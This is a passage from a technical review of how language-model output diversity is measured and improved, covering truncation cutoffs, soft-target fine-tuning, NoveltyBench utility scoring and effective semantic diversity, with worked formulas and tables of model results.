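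Banayeeanzade and colleagues measured each cutoff's precision, the share of retained tokens that are valid, and its recall, the share of valid continuations that remain reachable. In ten tests on creative and other open-ended prompts, they explored three successive tokens, trying 100 candidates at each step. No cutoff achieved perfect precision and recall together, and the trade-off worsened with each step. Larger models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families did only slightly better. With precision held at 80%, recall was low and did not rise steadily with model size.

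Some of the disorder in the ranking may come from the grader, which agreed with human annotators on about 81% of validity labels. Scattered grading mistakes would make even a perfect ranking look mixed. The pass mark is also strict, since a readable story that opened with "Inedible" scored 8 overall and failed. How each answer was finished mattered less, because the results hardly changed when Banayeeanzade and colleagues sampled ten continuations instead of using the most probable one.

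To see what better sorting could achieve, they spent the first two steps sampling only from tokens that had passed the grader, then let the model continue normally. The average distance in meaning between answers was 0.40. With the best settings that kept validity at 80% or more, the average was 0.33 for top-k sampling, which keeps a fixed number of tokens, and 0.25 for both top-p and unfiltered sampling. These averages have spreads of 0.11 to 0.15, so the advantage over top-k is modest.

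Small losses at each token can add up over a long answer, because precision and recall for the whole answer are each a product of step-by-step averages. Suppose that at m of the steps, any cutoff with at least 95% precision loses at least 18% of the valid continuations. If 90% of whole answers must be valid, the theorem in *Sampling More, Getting Less* limits the reachable share of valid answers to about 21% when m is 10 and 3% when m is 20. The calculation assumes an even choice among the retained tokens. It also depends on such difficult steps being common, so this kind of loss matters much more for stories than for city names.

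### A good ranking is not enough

Even when the tokens are ranked perfectly, there is a second problem, which Banayeeanzade and colleagues call shape. A distribution has the right shape if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers that begin with it. For a random digit, each of the ten digits should have a probability of 10%. Real distributions usually fall steeply over the first few tokens and then decline slowly over a long tail.

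Temperature cannot correct this shape. Suppose, for example, that the ranking is perfect, with the ten digits above every invalid token, and that each token is 0.63 times as likely as the one ranked above it.

| Temperature | Valid digits | Effective number of digits among valid answers | Top-90% support size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 5.6 | 5 |
| 2 | 90% | 8.2 | 10 |
| 4 | 68% | 9.5 | 20 |

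Quadrupling the temperature makes the choice among digits almost even, but it also makes nearly a third of the answers invalid. The support size of 20 shows that some answers are invalid, since only ten tokens are valid, but it doesn't measure how often they occur. Real models have longer tails, so invalid tokens would gain probability even faster.

In this example, keeping only the top ten tokens would remove every invalid answer and leave the even choice intact. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested this method on tasks where they could list all the valid answers. At each step, they set the cutoff to the number of valid tokens, without specifying which tokens were valid. With this cutoff, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named only valid US states and chose evenly among them. Ordinary filters did worse because they keep a fixed number of tokens or a fixed share of the probability, which does not match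 the number of valid tokens at every step.

The same cutoff often came close to perfect on sequences of independent random digits, but did worse when the sum of the numbers was limited. A model may therefore rank tokens well for a familiar list but poorly for a task with constraints. The cutoff also works only when the number of valid tokens is known.

### Training towards a known distribution

Fine-tuning can change how tokens rank by probability, as well as the probabilities themselves, so it can correct faults that temperature cannot. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, studied models that were too repetitive and models that were too varied. They used the collision probability, C = Σp², which is the chance that two independent replies match. Their ratio R is the model's C divided by the target distribution's C. A model is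 too repetitive if R is above 1 and too varied if R is below 1.

Limited training data can cause either fault. With p for the target probabilities and b for the average error in the model's probabilities over many training runs,

E[R] = 1 + [variance + Σb² + 2Σpb] / C(p).

The variance between training runs and the squared errors can only increase repetition, but the last term, 2Σpb, can increase or reduce it. Suppose the target gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the model always gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The variance is then zero, Σb² is 0.02 and 2Σpb is −0.16, so R is 0.83 and the model is more varied than the target.

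With an even target, however, R can fall below 1 only if the model gives some invalid answers, because two replies from a model that names only days of the week will match at least one time in seven on average. An R of exactly 1 does not show that the answers are valid, since a model that chose evenly among seven months would also have a collision probability of one in seven.

Skobelev and colleagues prove that the target's and the model's collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model, the quantity that soft-target training minimises. This bound is loose for broad targets. With 100 equally likely answers and a divergence of 0.01, the bound implies only that the model's effective number of answers (1/C, where C is its collision probability) is at least 9. The same divergence limits invalid answers much more tightly, because their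 share cannot exceed 1 − exp(−KL), which is about 1% here.

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Three of the models began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough data all four came close to 1. They also trained the models on human solutions to programming problems, counting similar programs as partial matches. The starting ratios there ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and training moved them towards 1 from both sides. This result covers only programs that the software could parse, so it shows that the variety among usable programs became more suitable but doesn't show that the models produced more usable programs.

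The researchers trained these models on examples from the target distribution. Baldelli and colleagues instead trained on numbers and then asked for cities, so a low training loss does not guarantee that the cities are valid.

### How dropping failures improves a score

A test with medical multiple-choice questions shows how much a score can leave out when it covers only valid outputs. The correct answers should be spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and a strict parser rejects any reply with a missing, repeated or malformed field.

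The score is the total variation distance from an even spread, which here is the share of correct answers that would have to change position to make the spread even. Baldelli and colleagues compute it first for the questions that parse, then over all 1,000 attempts, treating a failure as a fifth outcome that should never occur.

| Model | Parsed, original | Soft | Distance among parsed questions, original | Soft | Distance over all attempts, original | Soft |
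|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100% | 21.2% | 0.166 | 0.061 | 0.166 | 0.788 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.9% | 76.7% | 0.240 | 0.178 | 0.240 | 0.262 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 100% | 0.284 | 0.184 | 0.284 | 0.184 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 19.7% | 61.6% | 0.209 | 0.205 | 0.803 | 0.384 |

Among parsed questions, GPT-OSS-20B appears to improve more than any other model here. The improvement in balance is probably real, since 212 questions with no preferred position would have an average distance of about 0.05 by chance alone. But nearly four out of five of its attempts were unusable. For Gemma-3-1B, by contrast, the distance among parsed questions barely changed while the share of usable questions tripled. Only Qwen3-14B improved its balance without any change in validity.

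Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B produced no valid questions after soft-target training, so the distance among parsed questions cannot be computed for them. An average over the remaining models would leave out the two worst failures.

The distance over all attempts does not always reflect how balanced the parsed questions are. If every position holds less than 25% of all attempts, the distance equals the share of failures. For GPT-OSS-20B, 21.2% of attempts parsed, so the distance is 0.788 regardless of balance. A reader needs both the parse rate and the distance among parsed questions to distinguish failures from imbalance.

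### When a good answer is missing from the list

Strict validity checks can also make a model look worse than it is. On Zhang and colleagues' six lists of answers, soft-target training raised the normalised entropy of Qwen3-14B's listed answers from 0.297 to 0.830, where 1 means that all listed answers are equally likely. For a list of 30 answers, those entropies correspond to effective numbers of about 3 and 17. However, the share of the model's answers that were on the lists fell from 79.5% to 65.1%. Ten replies would therefore contain between six and seven listed answers on average instead of about eight, but with far less repetition.

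But two of the lists are incomplete. Models that Zhang and colleagues had trained on the other categories produced "Aromatherapist" and "Agronomist" when asked for occupations beginning with A. Both are real occupations, but neither is among the 17 listed. Baldelli and colleagues therefore treat answers outside the two incomplete lists as diversity, and answers outside the four complete lists as a real drawback.

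The average does not show how large that effect is. If none of Qwen3-14B's answers matched the two incomplete lists, about 98% of its answers in the other four categories would have to be valid to produce an average of 65.1%, compared with only 48% if every answer in those two categories matched.

Validity also fell when Qwen3-14B trained on five of the six lists instead of on numbers. On the sixth category, 72.2% of its answers were on the list, compared with 98.4% when the training included that category. Including it improved both variety and validity, while training on the other categories alone mainly taught the model to spread its choices.

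The lists also allow a rough estimate for the 102 open requests, where soft-target training raised Qwen3-14B's unique-output rate from 10.9% to 49.1%. If 35% of its replies were invalid, as on the lists, and every invalid reply was a different string, there would still be about 14 different valid answers per hundred replies, compared with at most 11 before training. Under this pessimistic assumption, the number of different valid answers still rose, but by much less than the unique-output rate suggests. For Qwen3-1.7B, whose original rate was 22.5%, the same calculation gives a minimum of only about five different valid answers per hundred replies, so its valid variety may have fallen.

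## How can variety be scored by its usefulness?

A valid answer can still be useless to the person who asked. Ten gift suggestions may all name real gifts but be dull, or they may describe the same leather wallet in ten ways. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark designed to account for both problems. It gives credit to an answer only if it differs in substance from earlier answers, and it gives better answers more credit.

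### Ten answers and how the benchmark groups them

NoveltyBench has two sets of prompts. The team wrote the 100 prompts in the Curated set, which cover random choices ("Roll a make-believe 20-sided die"), facts with many correct answers ("List a capital city in Africa"), creative writing ("Tell me a riddle") and opinions ("What's the best car to get in 2023?"). Eight team members also answered each of these prompts to provide a human baseline. The WildChat set has 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o selected prompts that allow several good answers, and in a check of 100 prompts it agreed with human labels 85% of the time. Some of the WildChat prompts, such as "How can I learn to code?", may therefore not call for variety.

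The model under test answers each prompt ten times, in separate conversations at temperature 1. The software then sorts the answers into semantic classes. Two answers belong to different classes only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. By this rule, two stories with the same plot but different character names belong to the same class.

To automate the rule, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand. They trained a small text classifier on 1,000 of the pairs and tested it on the other 100, where it agreed with the human label 79% of the time. (An appendix puts the accuracy at 71%, but on 100 pairs only 79% fits the F1 score, another accuracy measure, that the paper gives in both places.)

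The software takes the ten answers in order and compares each one with a randomly chosen member of every existing class. It puts the answer in the first class that matches, or starts a new class if none does. The number of classes at the end is the distinct count. Among the 20 models in the original test, all now old, the average distinct count ranged from 1.76 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.74 for Llama-3.2-1B.

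### From ratings to utility

A reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer, then rates each of the ten. Its raw scores have no natural scale, so Zhang, Diddee and colleagues convert them to whole numbers from 1 to 10. They chose the conversion so that the ratings of 2,400 answers from an older benchmark would have the same distribution as GPT-4's quality scores.

The last ingredient is a simulated user who reads the answers one at a time. After each answer, the user asks for another with a fixed probability, the patience, and otherwise stops. With ρ for the patience, u(i) for the rating of answer i, and new(i) equal to 1 if the answer starts a new class and 0 if it repeats an old one, the utility of k answers is

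utility = (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ^k) × Σ ρ^(i−1) × new(i) × u(i).

The user reaches answer i with probability ρ^(i−1), so the sum is the total value the user can expect to collect. The fraction in front divides this by the number of answers the user can expect to read. The benchmark sets ρ at 0.8 and k at 10, so the user reads 4.5 answers on average and has a 13% chance of reaching the tenth. After this division, the first three answers have weights of 0.224, 0.179 and 0.143, the tenth has a weight of 0.030, and all ten weights add up to 1.

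| Ten answers | Distinct count | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different answers rated 2 | 10 | 2.0 |
| One answer rated 10, then nine repeats | 1 | 2.2 |
| Three different answers rated 8, then seven repeats | 3 | 4.4 |
| One answer rated 8, seven repeats, then two new answers rated 8 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Ten different answers rated 8 | 10 | 8.0 |

Three good answers followed by seven repeats score 8 × (0.224 + 0.179 + 0.143), or about 4.4. That is more than twice the score of ten different but poor answers, although only three of the answers are distinct. If two of the three good answers come last, the score falls to 2.3, because the user has probably stopped by then.

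The order is a matter of luck, since the model draws each answer independently. For a single prompt this makes utility noisy, but averaging over many prompts removes most of the noise. The expected value depends only on how likely each answer is and how good it is. The chance that answer a first appears in reply i is p(a) × (1 − p(a))^(i−1), so with correct grouping

E[utility] = (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ^k) × Σ_a u(a) p(a) Σ_i [ρ(1 − p(a))]^(i−1),

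where i runs from 1 to k. A model that chooses evenly among three answers rated 8 has an expected utility of 3.8.

A repeated answer adds nothing to the score because the user already has that suggestion. This makes sense for riddles but less sense for car recommendations, where the user may want a consistent answer. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues acknowledge this, pointing out that one person asked repeatedly for the best car would keep naming the same one, while different people would name many.

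The patience setting also affects which models score higher. At a patience of 0.8, a model that always gives the same answer, rated 9, would score 2.0, while one that gives ten different answers, each rated 4, would score 4.0. Below a patience of about 0.56, the repetitive model would score higher. The real models followed this pattern. The larger Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models scored higher than the smaller ones when only the first answer counted, but their scores fell faster as the patience rose.

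At the standard setting, Llama-3.2-1B had the highest distinct count but a utility of only 2.81. GPT-4o produced 2.88 classes, fewer than half as many, and had a utility of 3.27. Gemma-2-2B had the highest utility, 4.63, with 5.66 classes and better answers than Llama-3.2-1B's.

### Counting only what works

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem, that random tokens are as varied as text can be but useless. Its measure, effective semantic diversity, aims to count differences only among outputs that are good enough to use.

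They tested it first on programs, where software can check quality without a judge. Each of their 108 tasks describes some input, such as a list of groups of four numbers, and asks for any function that processes it. A model writes 32 programs per task. A program is valid if it runs without error and returns a result on every test input. Two valid programs have the same behaviour if they return identical results on all the test inputs, even if their code differs. The score is the number of different behaviours among the valid programs, divided by 32. For example, if 20 programs are valid and have 12 different behaviours, the score is 12/32, or 37.5%.

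This check is objective but undemanding. A model could score 100% by writing 32 functions that each ignore the input and return a different constant.

Shypula and colleagues also define a pairwise version, the share of pairs that differ, but it has the flaw of counting a working program and a broken one as different. If 16 of the 32 programs are identical and the other 16 crash, 52% of the pairs count as different, although the user has received only one distinct working program. The simpler fraction gives 3%. They say that the simpler fraction is adequate for most of their experiments. They need the pairwise version when they compare only valid programs, which leaves no pairs of working and broken programs.

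Preference tuning trains a model towards outputs that people or a reward model prefer. For programs, it reduced the variety of words and code structure but raised effective semantic diversity. Among valid programs, preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than models with only supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers. But they wrote so many more valid programs that they still produced more distinct ones.

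Stories have no equivalent of running without error, so GPT-4.1 mini judged them. It rated the quality V of each story and the similarity of pairs of stories, both from 0 to 1, and the score for a pair is

V(first) × V(second) × (1 − similarity).

This formula has no threshold. It weights the score heavily by quality, so halving the quality of both stories cuts the score to a quarter. The table shows the effect on four models built on Llama-3.1-8B, with all figures on a scale from 0 to 100. Tülu 3 is a family of fine-tuned versions, and Instruct is Meta's own assistant model.

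| Model | Quality | Difference, ignoring quality | Effective semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.9 |
| Tülu 3, supervised fine-tuning only | 58.6 | 60.2 | 19.8 |
| Tülu 3, with preference tuning | 88.8 | 30.7 | 18.1 |
| Instruct | 37.3 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

The preference-tuned Tülu model's stories varied less than half as much as the pretrained model's, but its score was almost twice as high because the judge rated its stories much better. Whether preference tuning helped or harmed diversity therefore depends on how heavily the measure weights quality.

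In Shypula and colleagues' statistical tests, preference-tuned models beat both pretrained and supervised ones on stories. The raw scores are more mixed. Meta's own assistant models scored below their pretrained versions in 10 of 12 comparisons. The average difference between Tülu models with and without DPO, one of the study's preference-tuning methods, was only 0.02 points over 12 comparisons. The improvement from a pretrained model to any Tülu model is better supported.

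The two benchmarks also show different trends with model size. Shypula and colleagues found that larger models generally had somewhat higher effective semantic diversity, but NoveltyBench utility fell from 4.63 to 3.93 to 3.77 as Gemma 2 grew from 2 to 9 to 27 billion parameters. The tasks differ, but the formulas may also contribute to the different trends. Utility adds up ratings, so several mediocre new answers can outweigh one excellent answer. Multiplying two quality scores penalises mediocre answers much more.

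### Mistakes in grouping

Baldelli and colleagues give an example of how badly grouping can fail. They asked the original GPT-OSS-20B for the best car to get in 2023. Most of its ten answers recommended either the Toyota RAV4 or the Tesla Model 3, in different words. The classifier sorted the answers into nine classes, and the utility was 8.37. With only two classes, the utility could have been at most 4.0, even with perfect ratings. The soft-target version suggested cars including a Toyota Camry, a Honda Civic and a Mercedes-Benz GLE, and scored 4.34.

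Random errors would instead make repetitive models look more varied than they are and varied models look less varied. If the classifier were wrong on one comparison in five, independently each time, ten equivalent answers would form 2.0 classes on average, and ten different answers would form only 5.5. The real errors cannot be this random, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged only 1.76 classes, below the 2.0 expected for equivalent answers. Near-identical answers are probably easy to match, while answers that name the same car but justify it differently are hard.

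*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) compared several automatic measures with human judgement on 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers. Eleven people judged whether the answers in each pair were meaningfully different, and the majority vote was the standard. The table gives each measure's correlation with that vote, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

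| Measure | All pairs | Many correct answers | Random choices | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Distance between embeddings | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| NoveltyBench classifier | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, told what should differ | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The classifier did worst on prompts such as "Name one Spanish-speaking country", the kind most like a request for a random city. People found these easy and agreed with one another 99% of the time. A language model also did well on them once it was told to look for a different correct answer. Each category has only 15 pairs, so 0.13 is a rough figure, but the example of the two cars is consistent with the classifier's trouble with short answers that are padded with extra words. For such prompts, extracting the name of the country or car and comparing strings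 may work better than judging the whole reply.

A language model without such guidance is not necessarily better than a trained classifier. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and o1-mini matched the human labels on 100 of NoveltyBench's pairs less well than the original classifier did. A new classifier, trained on the same labels but with a different underlying model, reached 78% accuracy. Because the two classifiers use different models but are almost equally accurate, the labels may be what limits accuracy, either because 1,000 pairs are too few or because many pairs are debatable.

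Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) cites earlier work by Tevet and Berant in which people's diversity ratings often also reflected the quality of the text. Jain and colleagues tried to avoid this by asking only whether two answers differed.

Even perfect judges would need a definition of difference, and researchers' definitions vary. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) train models with a reward that gives equal weight to variety in genre, style, tone and named entities such as characters. Changing only the characters' names can therefore raise the reward, but it earns no credit under NoveltyBench's rule. Stories below a set quality threshold receive no diversity reward.

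Small changes in procedure make distinct counts from different papers hard to compare, even when the classifier is the same. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) draw 15 answers at temperature 0.6 instead of ten at temperature 1, and compare each answer with all earlier ones instead of one per class. The extra comparisons create more chances of a match, so with the hypothetical error rate of one in five, ten different answers would form 4.5 classes instead of 5.5.

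Xu and Zhang also report quality separately instead of merging it into one score. When Qwen3-8B reasoned in Hebrew rather than English before answering in English, the number of classes as a share of answers rose from 29% to 41%, while the average quality rating given by GPT-4o mini fell from 96.8 to 95.5 out of 100. A single utility score would not have shown that nearly all of the change was in variety. However, an average over all answers does not show whether the new answers were as good as the repeated ones.

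### Preferences in the ratings

The reward model adds its own errors. Baldelli and colleagues asked for one birthday gift for a friend turning 25. The original GPT-OSS-20B produced eight classes and a utility of 8.40, so the credited answers must have had an average rating of at least 9.0. The soft-target version produced ten classes and a utility of 5.34, so its average rating was about 5.3. Many of its answers were bare phrases, such as "Luxury leather wallet", while the original model added a sentence on why the gift was practical or stylish.

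A user who asked for "just one" suggestion might be equally happy with either style. The reward model's scores may have reflected the explanation more than the idea. Length cannot fully explain the scores, though. The hard-target version, whose ideas included a cutting board with a "lifetime woodworm seal", gave somewhat fuller answers than the soft-target one but scored only 3.95.

A reward model also does not reliably check facts. When asked for a winner of the Fields Medal, a mathematics prize, the original GPT-OSS-20B once replied "Ada Levine (2024)". No such winner exists, and the prize has no 2024 edition. The invented name can still form its own class, which then adds to the utility because the lowest rating is 1. Ten different answers rated 1 score 1.0, slightly more than one answer rated 4 and given ten times, which scores 0.9. Setting the rating of invalid answers to zero would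 remove this credit in tasks with checkable answers.

The choice of quality measure can also make quality and variety appear to conflict. Jain and colleagues compared ways of getting more diverse answers from GPT-4o. When they measured diversity by vocabulary and quality with a reward model, more variety came with much lower quality. When they measured diversity with judges informed of what should differ in each task, and quality with a checklist written for each prompt, the loss in quality almost disappeared. Because they changed both measures at once, the comparison cannot show how much of the conflict came from the reward model. The checklist's five-point scale may also hide small losses.

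### Utility beside the unique-output rate

Even with perfect grouping and ratings, utility measures something different from the unique-output rate. The table applies the expected-utility formula to four imaginary models whose answers are all rated 8. The first two come from the earlier example of opposite rankings, in which the lopsided model gives one answer 92% of the time.

| Model | Unique-output rate, 100 samples | Expected utility |
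|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 8.6% | 2.4 |
| Five equally likely answers | 5% | 4.9 |
| 100 equally likely answers | 63% | 7.8 |
| 1,000 equally likely answers | 95% | 8.0 |

The five-answer model scores far higher on utility than the lopsided one, and someone who asks only a few times would also prefer it. Utility improves on the unique-output rate because it is sensitive to early repeats, gives credit for quality, and groups paraphrases together.

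Utility hardly distinguishes 100 possible answers from 1,000, because ten samples contain fewer than one repeat on average in either case. The difference is crucial for a user who wants thousands of different examples as training data, and a larger sample or the first-token distribution would reveal it.

Reward models could also underrate rare answers. None of these studies tests this, but it is plausible because reward models are trained on past preferences, which may include few comparisons involving an obscure city or an odd name for a horse. If a reward model gave each of the 1,000 equally likely answers a 4 because they were unfamiliar, the expected utility of the language model that produces them would fall from 8.0 to 4.0, below the 4.9 of the model with five familiar answers. The model with 1,000 answers would still be more useful to a novelist looking for a character name that readers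 have not met before.

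## When does broader support make answers more useful, and when less?

On NoveltyBench, Baldelli and colleagues found that soft-target fine-tuning raised the distinct count of all 12 models. Utility, which also accounts for the quality of each new class, rose on eight models and fell on four. Hard-target fine-tuning raised utility on the same eight models and lowered it on the same four. The table gives averages over the benchmark's 1,100 prompts and lists the models in order of their original unique-output rate on the 102 random requests.

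| Model | Original unique-output rate | Distinct count, original | Soft | Utility, original | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.8% | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.27 | 2.86 | 2.62 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.9% | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.33 | 3.03 | 2.78 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.4% | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.17 | 2.86 | 2.68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.5% | 3.6 | 5.2 | 3.38 | 3.84 | 3.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.9% | 3.3 | 5.3 | 3.39 | 4.10 | 3.85 |
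| Qwen3-4B | 11.9% | 3.2 | 5.1 | 2.92 | 3.56 | 3.32 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 13.3% | 2.6 | 3.6 | 2.30 | 2.55 | 2.53 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.5% | 4.1 | 6.7 | 2.80 | 3.14 | 3.09 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.2% | 5.1 | 8.6 | 3.79 | 2.18 | 2.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.4% | 5.3 | 6.2 | 3.39 | 3.13 | 3.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 7.4 | 8.0 | 2.56 | 2.39 | 2.47 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 56.9% | 7.4 | 8.8 | 2.64 | 1.65 | 2.04 |

Soft-target fine-tuning failed most clearly on GPT-OSS-20B, where it raised the distinct count from 5.07 to 8.56 but cut utility from 3.79, the highest of the 12 models, to 2.18, the second lowest.

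### Curated and WildChat prompts

The WildChat set has ten times as many prompts as the Curated set, so it dominates these averages. For the eight models that gained, utility rose on both sets, by an average of 1.09 on Curated and 0.49 on WildChat. The other four models were less consistent.

| Model | Curated utility, original | Soft | WildChat utility, original | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.2 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
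| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.2 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.3 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

Both Llama models' utility rose slightly on Curated prompts and fell slightly on WildChat. If the two sets were weighted equally, the models' utility would have fallen by about 0.03, so they are best described as unchanged. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-0.6B lost utility on both sets.

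The WildChat figures also show that GPT-OSS-20B's answers were much worse in the soft-target version. The original model averaged 4.94 classes per prompt, so its credited answers had at most 75% of the total weight, even if every new class came before any repeat. Their average rating was therefore at least 3.64/0.75, or 4.9. The soft-target version averaged 8.64 classes, so its credited answers had at least 77% of the weight, even if its few repeats came as early as possible. Their average rating was therefore at most 1.98/0.77, or 2.6.

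### A success and a failure

Soft-target fine-tuning can make answers more useful, as it did when Qwen3-14B was asked where to buy a leather wallet. The original model repeated Levi's and Leatherman, and its answers formed three classes with a utility of 3.56. After fine-tuning, the ten answers formed ten classes, including Herschel, Tumi, Ssense and eBay, and the utility was 8.00. Every answer counted toward utility, so the average rating was also 8.0. The original model's answers that counted must have averaged at least 6.5, so most of the improvement came from offering more shops.

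Soft-target fine-tuning had the opposite effect on suggestions for a birthday gift for a friend turning 25. GPT-OSS-20B already had eight classes, so the two that fine-tuning added could raise utility only a little, and lower ratings cut it from 8.40 to 5.34. A user might not agree with those ratings. Four of the original suggestions that Baldelli and colleagues print are leather goods, including two passport holders with the friend's initials. The new suggestions include a Bluetooth speaker, a portrait in the style of a retro comic book and a Roku streaming stick.

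Other answers are worse. When Baldelli and colleagues asked for the best car of 2023, the hard-target version of GPT-OSS-20B suggested a "Honda Escape Hybrid Convertible" and a "Chevrolet Ford Explorer". Neither car exists, since Ford makes both the Escape and the Explorer. The training had broadened the model's choices to include word combinations that only sound like car names.

### Starting breadth

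The four models that lost utility were the ones whose answers were already varied, though Baldelli and colleagues do not mention this. All four began with a unique-output rate above 36%, while the eight that gained utility began below 23%. The four also began with at least 5.1 distinct classes per prompt, and the eight with at most 4.1. This suggests that broader support helps a model whose answers are concentrated on a few outputs and can hurt one whose answers are already varied.

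One reason broader support helps repetitive models more is the way utility is calculated. Utility is roughly the share of the weight that goes to new classes multiplied by their average rating. A model that chooses evenly between two classes gets 37% of the weight on average, and one that chooses among four gets 56%. Going from two classes to four therefore raises utility unless the average rating falls by more than a third. Going from ten classes to twenty raises the share only from 77% to 87%, so a 12% fall in ratings cancels the gain. If training broadens support but somewhat lowers answer quality in every model, the most repetitive models are the most likely to gain utility overall.

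This pattern is based on only 12 models, from four families, and one kind of training. The four losses fell on the four broadest models, which would happen by chance only once in 495 times if starting breadth were irrelevant and the 12 results were independent. But models from the same family are not independent, and the pattern was noticed only after the results were known, when many other patterns could have been noticed instead. No model started between 22.5% and 36.2%, so the data do not show where any threshold lies.

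Starting breadth is also a poor predictor of the size of the losses. GPT-OSS-20B lost the most utility, although its original unique-output rate was the lowest of the four models. On the Curated prompts alone, Llama-3.2-1B started with more classes than GPT-OSS-20B (7.5 against 6.4), yet Llama's utility rose slightly. Much of the original variety in Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B may have been wordy or malformed answers, as the analysis of the three reversals suggested. For those two models, a high starting rate may reflect weak instruction following, which could make the training less successful.

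A fairer test would compare prompts within one model. Individual examples fit the idea that soft-target fine-tuning helps more when the original answers are narrow. GPT-OSS-20B had two classes when asked for a haiku about a whale and a walnut tree, and fine-tuning raised its utility from 2.93 to 5.94. Qwen3-14B had nine classes when asked to name a grey filly, and its utility fell from 9.00 to 6.02. But Baldelli and colleagues chose these examples for their large changes in utility, and a prompt that starts near the maximum of 10 has little room to rise. The test would need one set of original answers to measure starting breadth and a separate set to measure the change.

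### Did the training damage the models more widely?

A loss of general ability could also lower utility. Baldelli and colleagues tested for this with TinyBenchmarks, which estimate a model's results on five standard tests from 100 questions each. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, fell from 0.62 to 0.02 with soft targets and to 0.03 with hard targets. Its overall score fell from 0.463 to 0.332, the largest drop among the 12 models.

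Damage this severe makes GPT-OSS-20B a poor example of what broader support does on its own. But a loss of general ability does not explain the results across all the models, because the overall score also fell on five of the eight models that gained utility. It fell by about 0.06 on both Gemma-3-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, yet utility rose on Gemma-3-1B and fell on Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen3-1.7B's utility rose even though its arithmetic accuracy dropped from 0.69 to 0.48.

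The damage also varied across tests. Averaged over the 12 models, the estimated GSM8K score fell from 0.645 to 0.529 with soft targets. The score on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, rose from 0.538 to 0.582, and the score on a test of common-sense pronoun resolution rose slightly. GSM8K's arithmetic problems usually require several written steps, whereas the other two tests only require choosing between given options. This fits Baldelli and colleagues' suggestion that training on bare numbers teaches models to answer briefly. It could also explain why GPT-OSS-20B did so badly on WildChat, where many requests need a long reply, and why most of its multiple-choice questions no longer had the right format. Baldelli and colleagues do not report answer lengths, which would show whether the models did answer more briefly.

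Brevity itself may also have lowered the ratings, as in the gift example, but it cannot fully explain them. Qwen3-14B's shop names averaged a rating of 8.0 without any explanation, and adding one would not fix an answer like "Chevrolet Ford Explorer", which names two carmakers.

General flattening of the probabilities is a less likely cause, because perplexity on ordinary text mostly stayed about the same with soft targets. With hard targets, it was the same or lower for ten of the 12 models. The only clear increase was on Llama-3.2-1B, from 15.15 to 15.32 with soft targets and to 15.45 with hard targets. At least one of the two methods improved average perplexity on each of the seven text collections. But the evidence is weak for GPT-OSS-20B, because its perplexity went from 103.7 to 99.95 with soft targets, with 95% intervals of 47 to 274 before training and 48 to 230 after. Perplexity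 on web pages and newspaper text is also weak evidence of how a model distributes its probability when someone asks for a gift idea.

### Longer training

Baldelli and colleagues also trained four of the models on soft targets for longer, using 2,016 steps instead of 189. First-token support narrowed in all four, though it remained well above the original level.

| Model | Median support size, original | 189 steps | 2,016 steps | Utility, original | 189 steps | 2,016 steps |
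|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.5 | 466 | 166 | 2.80 | 3.14 | 2.99 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 | 211 | 54 | 3.39 | 4.10 | 3.82 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 | 25 | 10 | 2.17 | 2.86 | about 2.7 or less |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | 166 | 38.5 | 3.79 | 2.18 | 3.36 |

As support narrowed, utility fell on the first three models but rose on GPT-OSS-20B, recovering almost three quarters of the loss while the distinct count dropped from 8.56 to 6.09. This is what one would expect if the short training had given the three bunched models useful breadth and GPT-OSS-20B too much.

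Utility and arithmetic accuracy also did not change together. After the longer training, GPT-OSS-20B's utility was no longer low although its accuracy on GSM8K was still only 0.03, so whatever destroyed its arithmetic was not enough to keep its utility low. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy returned to 0.69 while its utility fell.

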